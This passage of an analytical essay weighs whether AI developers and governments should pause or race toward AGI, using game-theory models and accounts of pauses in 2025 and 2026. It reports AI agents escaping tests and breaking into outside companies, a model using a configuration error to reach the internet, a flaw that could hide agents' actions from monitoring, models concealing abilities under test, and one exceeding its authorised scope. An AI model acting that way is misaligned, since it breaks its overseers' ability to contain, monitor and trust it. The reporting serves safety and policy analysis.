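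The paper upset many people who worry about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations, people's actual preferences and their consent. He thinks an average person would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. In the comments on Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit says it treats the patient's wishes as irrelevant to whether the surgery should happen. Another commenter argues that the same reasoning would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that if they had, humanity would probably be extinct by now.

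Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole of ethics, but thinks we should work out what each part of a complicated view implies. He also thinks governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than about everyone who might ever live.

The objection about preferences affects even a purely selfish decision, unlike the objection about future generations. A selfish person needn't value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. If they value the longer life only twice as much, the break-even probability falls from 97% to 50%. If they value it about 11% more, the probability falls to 10%, the figure used earlier for a chief executive. Bostrom allows for people who value each extra year less than the last, but his main setting for this changes the delays only moderately.

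### Early or late?

Some people think safety researchers do their best work on systems close to the dangerous ones, so a developer should get as near to those as it can and then pause. Bostrom summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, safety work removes 5% of the risk each year before AGI exists. Once researchers can study the real system, they remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, then 5% a year again. If AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best pause after it arrives is about nine months. If people could bring AGI forward, they would do best to have it at once and then wait 1.3 years.

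He chose these rates for illustration, and nobody has measured them. Slow work can also add up, since roughly six years of earlier work at 10% a year would remove about half the risk, as much as the sixteen months of fast progress. Some of what a developer needs takes calendar time however good its models are. It has to train people and build secure data centres, and it may need laws that take years to pass. It also has to see how systems behave over months of ordinary use.

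An early pause may also lead to rules that outlast it. Grace lists genetic engineering among her examples of restraint. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on precautions that would allow most of the work to restart, and the US government issued guidelines in 1976. A developer that has already practised stopping and restarting will probably do it better when more is at stake, and its rivals will have some evidence about whether it keeps its word.

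The objection to slowing down early is that it uses up the lead. A developer that spends five weeks of its lead on a fairly harmless model in 2026 can't spend them again on a dangerous one in 2028. Bostrom adds that people who pause too early may decide it was pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help. This counts against long early pauses much more than against short ones.

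A pause can also make the next model a bigger jump than usual, because factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods while training is stopped. If computing power grows fourfold a year, developers would have twice as much after six months. People would have missed the chance to learn from the models in between. If the danger grows more than in proportion to the size of the jump, as in the example of the ten experiments, the bigger jump could cancel the benefit of the pause.

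The build-up of computing power during a pause is mainly a problem if the pause is long, every developer joins it, and it ends without any limit on the next training run. Grace complains that people who discuss AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as overwhelming, and this build-up is a good example. It comes to about 5% in two weeks. Developers can use the idle chips for safety research, and after a longer pause they can return to full scale in steps. A long pause may also reduce orders for new chips. If only one developer stops, its rivals keep building the intermediate models, so the world still learns from them.

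A developer that waits until the end to slow down may not recognise the last safe moment, because a system that has learned to hide its abilities would look weaker than it is. Testing can itself be dangerous, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Competition is also likely to be fiercest near the end. If AI is doing much of the research by then, the developer will lose more progress with each week of delay than it would now.

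A developer can both take short pauses now, mostly to learn how to pause, and save most of its lead for a system it has specific reasons to fear. Saving the lead makes less sense if the developer expects rivals to have caught up by then.

### Waiting in order to learn

Besides making a system safer, waiting can let a developer learn how dangerous the system already is. Fudenberg and Koh cite Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) for a model of a race to deploy a risky technology, in which waiting allows further learning.

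Testing can be worth a lot even if it doesn't change the design. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its design has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe three times out of four, and that the design is otherwise safe. The overall risk of catastrophe is then 15%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, launching now has an expected payoff of −0.5W, where W is the gain from winning. Suppose also that a few weeks of testing would reveal whether the design has the flaw, and that nobody would launch a design known to have it. Testing first then has an expected payoff of 0.8W.

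While the developer tests, a rival might launch the same design untested, which would be worth −2.2W to the developer. Testing first is still better than launching now if the chance of this is below about 43%, or below about 28% if the test would miss the flaw half the time. It is therefore in the developer's interest to give up a large part of its lead to run a good test, and often a smaller part to run a poor one.

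Bostrom also adds crude tests to his model, which a system with a 20% risk fails only one time in five. They still let people launch early when results are good and wait when they are bad, which a fixed launch date does not allow. In the scenario with AGI five years away, the expected pause is 1.1 years if the system's real risk on arrival is 1%, and 5.5 years if it is 99%. On average, the tests lengthen the pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and reduce the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and leave the risk slightly higher, because the time saved is worth more than the extra safety of a longer pause.

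### Signs that it is time to slow or resume

A developer can't observe the chance of catastrophe directly, but it can measure several things that the models treat as important.

| What to measure | Reason to slow | Reason to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in tests | The model gets round its controls, or fails tests that earlier models passed | It passes several new tests, including some by outsiders |
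| New abilities | It can do something dangerous that no safeguard covers | Safeguards for that ability have survived serious attack |
| Results of safety work | Researchers are finding and fixing serious flaws every week | They find little more to fix, and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Nearest rival | It is unusually far behind, or is slowing too | It is about to draw level and won't slow |
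| Next training run | It would be a much bigger jump than the last | The developer can divide it into smaller steps, with tests between |

With the payoffs used above, a week's delay that cuts the risk from 15% to 14% is worth giving up nearly three percentage points of the developer's chance of winning. Few developers could estimate either change that precisely. But a developer hardly needs precise estimates to see that delay is worthwhile if a week of work has just uncovered a way for the model to escape and the nearest rival is two months behind.

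The signs can conflict, as when safety work stalls while the risk is still high. In Bostrom's model, that is often a reason to launch, because waiting no longer helps. But if a developer's rivals have also stopped, it is a reason to stay stopped and try a different approach, as long as the risk is above the developer's break-even probability. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested, so a developer should give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one.

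A developer should also write down its conditions for resuming before it stops. During a pause, people with products to sell will want to end it early, while people who fear the system can always find a reason to wait another month. Bostrom compares this reluctance to resume to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. One of Grace's examples is that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

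## The same judgement for the United States and China

Governments face the same choice as companies, with more at stake. Unlike companies, they can also sign treaties, send inspectors, cut off a rival's supply of chips or attack its data centres.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for the United States racing in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and to squeeze a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far better technology beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be just as decisive,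 and that a few months might be enough if AI rapidly improves itself. In his view, the winner could even destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

He also fears that a Chinese victory would be permanent. Past dictators had to worry about coups and revolts, but a ruler with obedient robot soldiers and police would not, and AI could monitor every citizen for signs of dissent. The Communist Party could then lock in its values at home and impose its will abroad. Americans would suffer from this too, so it matters even if the United States considers only its own interests. The prospect of permanent rule makes defeat worse, so a country needs more trust in its rival before it pauses.

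Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful" because breaking out of one would be too easy. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. If both had gone down to zero, the first to build a few could have threatened everyone. He thinks a halt to superintelligence would be unstable in the same way. A government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see how much power it offers, so it will have both a reason to sign a treaty and a temptation to break it.

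But Aschenbrenner wants the United States to have a lead of about two years so that it can use part of that lead to slow down, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period. He thinks a lead of two months would leave no margin for safety. Once the United States was clearly winning, he would have it offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for China accepting safety rules. He and the people who want to slow down now disagree mostly about whether the lead or the agreement has to come first.

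### If superintelligence is that powerful

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts Aschenbrenner's view of what superintelligence could do but argues that a state would have to get past three dangers to win.

- **War.** If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have good reason to attack the data centres and chip factories before the project finished. The project would be too big to hide.
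- **Loss of control.** An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner's. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would find it hardest to control.
- **Concentrated power.** The people who controlled the AI would be as dominant at home as abroad, and American democracy would probably not survive.

For illustration, a state with an 80% chance of getting past each danger would have only a 51% chance of getting past all three.

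This is a good reply to people who expect total dominance. It applies less to a government that expects steady economic and military gains from AI, though such a government has less to fear from coming second.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of the race would dominate. Dominance may require being far ahead, not just reaching some level first. If AI progresses through many levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The follower can also steal the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five can stop the best-resourced state hackers. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a risk, so he wants the companies to lock down their secrets before anything else.

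They also think that racing undermines the safety research meant to make it survivable. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Much of their work is testing for danger, and a country gains little from a test if it can't stop when the result is bad. Other problems, such as persuading the loser of a race not to start a war, have no technical solution and take time however advanced the technology is.

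### Provoking the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma to show how these points change the game. Each country gets 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, 4 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a mutual race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because dominance is doubtful.

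They say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy with the new numbers. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant, because a country that races still never does worse than one that holds back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case against racing therefore depends on their two further arguments, that cooperation would bring extra benefits and that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race.

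The second can matter a great deal. Suppose a country that races has an 80% chance of provoking its rival into racing too. Racing is then worth 1.4 on average, and holding back is worth more if it lowers the chance that the rival races to below about 53%. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to trust only the order of their payoffs, so this is just an illustration.)

Whether the United States can provoke China depends on whether China is already racing. In July 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought neither country was truly in a race to AGI, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in China's rhetoric or investment that it was racing to AGI. But Roussel and colleagues report the American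 Enterprise Institute's objection that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is weak evidence about what the Chinese government wants, since Alibaba is a company, although companies and the government are hard to separate in China.

Abraham and colleagues also mention the possibility that the United States cares more about building the most advanced models and China more about spreading them through its economy. A country that mainly wants to use AI has less to gain from coming first. In the earlier example from their model, first place was worth 10 units more than second, and the harm from acceleration had to exceed 2 units to make restraint stable. For a country that values first place at only 4 units more than second, the harm would only have to exceed 0.8 units.

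### Four worlds

In Roussel and colleagues' model, whether a state should pause depends on four variables:

- The capability gap is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage runs from 0, if second place is as good as first, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is measured against the value of a safe victory, which counts as 1.
- Technological uncertainty covers how unsure everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence. The more there is, the less an advantage in capability or speed decides the race.

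Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which makes its AI completely safe but slower to arrive. A state that pauses can still win, so "pausing" here is closer to developing AI very carefully than to giving it up. When the two states are evenly matched and uncertainty is low, a state that pauses while the other races wins 18% of the time.

Depending on the variables, the two states end up in one of four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race. Trust is a stag hunt. In Subversion, the leader pauses out of caution and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

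The table gives the values of C at which each state should pause if the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. It compares an even match with one in which the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The formulas are in the paper's appendix, but the examples are not.

| State | Should pause if the rival pauses | Should pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
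| Either of two equals | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Leader with a 90% chance | Always | C above 1.0 |
| Follower with a 10% chance | C above 3.7 | C above 16.8 |

If defeat is as bad as victory is good and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as defeat, as in earlier sections, C is 4. Two evenly matched states are then in a stag hunt. But if one is well ahead, it should pause whatever its rival does, and the follower's best response is to pause too, so a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. If C is 2, the leader should still pause, but the follower would race, raising its chance of winning from 10% to 33%.

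This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a long lead gives the leader room to be cautious. It also suggests that the leader should want its rival to fear the technology, because that fear keeps the rival from exploiting the pause.

Greater uncertainty also favours pausing. Doubling it lowers the thresholds for two equally matched states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then adds less to a state's chance of winning. At a C of 4, each state should then pause even if its rival races.

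The model overstates the benefit of pausing by assuming that a pause removes all the danger. If the same pause only halved the risk, the thresholds for two equals at low uncertainty would rise to 3.8 and 18.7. A mutual pause would still be barely stable at a C of 4.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as more harmful than they once did. They cite public letters, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. They say little about how China's leaders see the danger, although the follower's fear matters most in their model. They concede that politicians who face an election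 every few years may not choose what is best for their country in the long run.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends another set of game models to risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. It also finds that these risks could create the conditions for cooperation.

### A simulation that came out for racing

niplav's simulation, which came out slightly in favour of racing, assumes that American restraint does little good. It cuts the risk of a Chinese catastrophe by only five percentage points and hands China a certain victory.

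In niplav's simulation, too, a safe Chinese victory is only somewhat worse than a safe American one. If both countries race, a safe American victory is worth 0.95 and a safe Chinese one 0.8, which rises to 0.85 if the United States stays out. niplav reasoned that daily life in China is tolerable for most people and that American officials might also use AI to seize power. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's fears would choose a much lower number for China, which would strengthen the case for racing.

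niplav then added another option, in which the United States stays out of the race and campaigns for an international project. The project would take about 20 years longer than an American sprint and carry a 2% risk. If the campaign had a 10% chance of success, this option was worth 0.748, slightly less than the 0.754 for racing. At 20% it was worth 0.774, so niplav concluded that campaigning pays if it succeeds at least 20% of the time. That was simply the next number niplav tried. On the same figures, the two options are equal at about 13%.

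Readers raised several objections. One pointed out that countries in a race respond to each other, so China might slow down if the United States did. niplav agreed but didn't know how to model it. Others said that few people who want a pause are asking the United States to surrender the race. A supporter of an international project thought the United States could campaign for one and keep racing until China signed up, because China would have no reason to sign if it knew that nobody would compete with it. Another said that a simulation with so many guesses gives a false sense of precision.

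niplav's own beliefs turn out to be the best illustration of that last point. The 10% and 20% risks were meant to represent a typical reader. In the later discussion, niplav gave a personal estimate of about 60% for the chance of doom, mostly from races, and about 45% if there was no race. With those figures in the simulation, racing would be worth at most 0.38 and not racing about 0.47. Restraint now cuts the risk by fifteen points instead of five, and that is enough to reverse the answer.

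### How much of the lead would safety cost?

Many American politicians and executives oppose safety rules because they think the rules would let China win. Scott Alexander tried to measure this effect in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025). He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, which he considered equivalent to a lead of one to two years.

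He then estimated the cost of following California's and New York's AI safety bills. These mostly require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, report bad results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. METR and Apollo Research do similar tests on budgets he estimated at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a large company, about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected the next major model to cost. People who had worked at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would bring the share closer to 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and chips that report their location, which safety campaigners would probably ask for next.

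The United States would then have 9.8 times China's computing power instead of 10 times. The table shows how much time this loss and some larger ones equal, assuming the computing power used for the largest models grows fourfold a year.

| What the United States does | Computing advantage | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its current advantage | 10 times | None |
| Adopts the bills' safety rules | 9.9 times | 3 days |
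| Adds outside audits and chip tracking | 9.8 times | 5 days |
| Adopts ten rules that each cost 10% | 3.5 times | 9 months |
| Sells advanced chips to China on a large scale | About 2 times | 14 months |

Alexander raised the ten expensive rules as a case in which safety might really mean losing the race. The figure for chip sales comes from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which projected how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Alexander finds it strange that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support the chip sales. Those sales don't seem to have gone ahead on a large scale so far. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) reports that Nvidia's latest forecast assumes no revenue from Chinese data centres.

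Chinese models are closer to American ones than the gap in computing power suggests, though the best American models are clearly ahead. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 58, and GPT-6 Astra had 53. Xiaomi said that month that its new model scored 46.3, ahead of two other Chinese models at 45 and 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The strongest open models are now mostly Chinese, so Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months in 2026 is a reasonable guide to the Chinese gap. By Epoch's other measure, the lag is a little over six months.

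Four to six months is much less than Alexander's one to two years. American companies may have better unreleased models. Chinese companies can also learn from what American companies publish, or steal from them, without matching their computing power. If China can catch up that way, extra computing power gives a shorter lead than he thought.

His conclusion about the safety rules still holds, because five days is a small part of even a four-month lead. It would not extend to ten expensive rules, or to a six-month pause by the United States alone, which would use up the whole gap. Aschenbrenner's plan is also in doubt, because the gap in released models is far shorter than the two years he wanted.

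The rules might even lengthen America's lead over China. California's law makes the largest companies describe how they protect their models from theft, and those protections also guard against Chinese spies. Location tracking would make it harder to smuggle American chips into China. Alexander also thinks that American caution would help Chinese officials who are arguing for caution.

He describes China's strategy as "fast follow". China accepts being a year or two behind on models while it learns to make better chips, and tries to win by putting AI into factories, robots and drones. He thinks China is calm about being behind because its leaders don't really believe in superintelligence. If he is right, China is not running the race that Aschenbrenner describes, and an American delay of a few days would hardly matter to it. But if Americans convinced China's leaders that superintelligence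 was dangerous, they might also convince them that it was worth racing for.

### Inspectors and saboteurs

If governments that distrust each other agree to a pause, they need a way to check that each is keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about this because inspections have worked best for weapons that look very different from civilian technology and have little to do with the rest of the economy, and they expect a superintelligence project to be like that. Their expectation looks doubtful in 2026, when the most advanced systems are commercial products that companies sell to millions of people. An inspector would have to tell a forbidden training run from one for the next version of a chatbot.

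The speed of inspection matters as much as its accuracy. Inspectors have to catch a cheat within weeks if a lead of a few months is decisive, as Aschenbrenner fears, but slow and imperfect inspections might be good enough if dominance takes a lead of several years. Large data centres are fairly easy to find, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better methods and hardware to let developers eventually do without them. They also distinguish verifying compliance from enforcing it, which means making cheating less worthwhile. They know of few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

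States could also threaten to wreck each other's projects. In 2025, safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains that under MAIM, a rival sabotages any bid for dominance before it succeeds, instead of retaliating afterwards. The rival might start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

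IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates two claims people make about deterrence between the United States and China. One is a prediction that China would sabotage an American project to avoid being disempowered, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The other is a recommendation to try to bring about a world in which the two countries advance slowly together under the threat of sabotage. Someone can believe the prediction and still think the recommendation is reckless.

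The threat of sabotage matters to a selfish state because sabotage hurts only the state that races, whereas a catastrophe hurts both. Suppose a state puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and thinks a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning is good. Breaking a pause would gain it, on average, half the value of winning. If sabotage would be as bad for it as winning is good, a one-third chance of being sabotaged first is enough to cancel that gain. The threat could therefore hold back a state that the risk of catastrophe alone would not.

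MAIM could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that wrongly believes a rival is training a forbidden system in a particular data centre and fires missiles at it. As AI projects get better at resisting hackers, missiles may become the only threat left. A government that hasn't understood the threat, or doesn't believe it, won't be deterred by it. They are unsure whether MAIM would make nuclear war more or less likely than a race would, and expect it to buy time at best.

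A government that trusts neither treaties nor threats can instead prepare to withstand harm from a rival's AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make itself harder to harm rather than try to win the race or slow it. For example, it should strengthen its AI systems and develop ways to counter an enemy's. A country that could survive coming second would have less to fear from pausing, so this advice may still be useful to supporters of a slowdown.

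### Where the two governments stand

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an arms control agreement on AI. His *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) describes one race between a few companies and another between two superpowers, both restrained only by money and physical limits.

The two governments have since started talking. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

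Trump has been clear that he doesn't intend to slow down. The day after the announcement, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue*, 2026). On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). The same day, he signed a voluntary safety accord with American AI companies. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026).

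If the two countries are in a stag hunt, an unconditional promise never to slow down is a mistake even for a president who cares only about American interests. It gives China a reason to race, because China would expect nothing in return for slowing down. The United States would give up much less by offering to slow down if China does, with inspections, because it could return to full speed if China refused or cheated. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, as Trump may well believe, he loses little by refusing to slow down, and China wouldn't keep to a pause anyway unless it faced serious consequences for cheating.

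Presidents also say things for effect, and Trump may be more willing to bargain in private. The incident channel could give each country early practice in telling the other the truth about its accidents, though it doesn't limit how fast either one goes. Abraham and colleagues think that cooperation depends on both governments sharing the same view of the risk and knowing that they share it. Governments that tell each other about their near misses are more likely to reach that understanding than governments that learn about them from spies.

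## What developers did in 2025 and 2026

If caution can benefit a leading developer, some should slow down alone, especially after seeing that their own systems are dangerous; if it never can, none should. The leading American companies had several chances to do so in 2026, and they slowed down slightly.

Some pauses are consistent with the common view. A developer might halt training for a week to fix a leak, just as a racing driver stops for new tyres to finish the race sooner. A pause is harder to explain as part of racing if the developer loses a lot of ground or stays paused after the repair.

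### Promises that depended on rivals

In 2025 the companies mostly wrote rules about what they would do later. In April, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that the danger had really changed, and it would announce that it was relaxing them. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against its use in making weapons, though it had not yet established that the model needed them. Neither OpenAI's revision nor Anthropic's added protections involved stopping any training.

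In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it had made in 2023 to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is good evidence for the common view, because a company known for its caution decided it would lose too much by stopping while others caught up. But the new rule still leaves room for caution when Anthropic has a significant lead, much as the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model can use its lead to be safer. With leads of about seven weeks, Anthropic would seldom be in that position for long.

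Anthropic was also holding back its most capable model, Claude Mythos, at the time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Mythos had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of the company, quotes Amodei as writing in October that the delay lasted from February to June and probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, no other act of restraint in these two years sacrificed as much. But Anthropic delayed only the release, and a developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

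According to The Next Web, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown in early June and within days released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic then had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that government officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Because the government imposed these delays, they don't show what the companies would have chosen for themselves.

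### The summer's escapes

In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also reached real systems during tests. Those models were deliberately run without their normal cyber safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

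Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August the company announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

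OpenAI's pause ended in time for it to launch GPT-6 Astra. The company had pledged to stop developing any model that reached the "critical" level of danger in its policy until it could build better controls. On 1 September it rated Astra critical for cyberattacks, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with the strongest cyber abilities restricted. The new controls may have been good enough by then, but a company in a hurry would also have wanted to reach that conclusion by early September.

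Anthropic announced at the end of August that it had paused too. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks. It also stopped developing new product features, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and assigned some of its model researchers to safeguards. Each team had to meet set security standards before returning to its previous work. This went further than fixing a security flaw, since product staff spent weeks away from building products. Still, as Axios pointed out, neither company was stopping.

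Between the July breach and these announcements, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They wanted government help with the tools for pacing but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they wanted only the option of a pause.

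The statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. But by the end of August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped some of their training without any agreement. The pressure evidently allows pauses of a few weeks, though the signatories may well have had something much longer in mind.

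### What Amodei offered to do alone

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains why he changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, might take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He urged every leading company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

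His essay of 12 September contains three proposals, of which Anthropic adopted one on its own:

| Proposal | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the same access as employees | Anthropic, immediately and whatever its rivals do |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help |
| Coordinate with authoritarian governments, with checks on compliance | The United States and its allies |

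Evaluators don't slow a developer down much, but they can let rivals see whether it is keeping a promise. The limits on speed would set a developer back significantly, and they depend on every developer taking part. Amodei made a case for slowing down together, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. His argument gives no company a reason to slow down first.

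Anthropic's share prospectus, published on 26 October, has the same limit. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company would host evaluators but do no further pacing unless the whole industry did. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to restrain.

Altman agreed with Amodei and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead.

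Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, taking almost the reverse of the usual position. In mid-September he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and offered as evidence that Meta had chosen by itself to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These promises concern supervision more than the speed of development, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

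### Did the pauses last?

OpenAI had to stop again in September, when one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company halted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and stopped using its most capable models internally. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed both on 1 October.

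During the pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped onto the live internet, and OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had also found flaws during an earlier review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards. On 22 October, three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood said they hadn't verified the fixes.

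OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as dangerous, so OpenAI might have shelved it even without any fear of catastrophe.

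Anthropic's next step did not follow an incident. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced several measures that the company was taking alone. Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by then. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

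Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

| Developer and time in 2026 | What it held back | Length | Length as a share of a seven-week lead |
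|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of Mythos | About four months | About 250% |
| OpenAI, August | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks | 29% |
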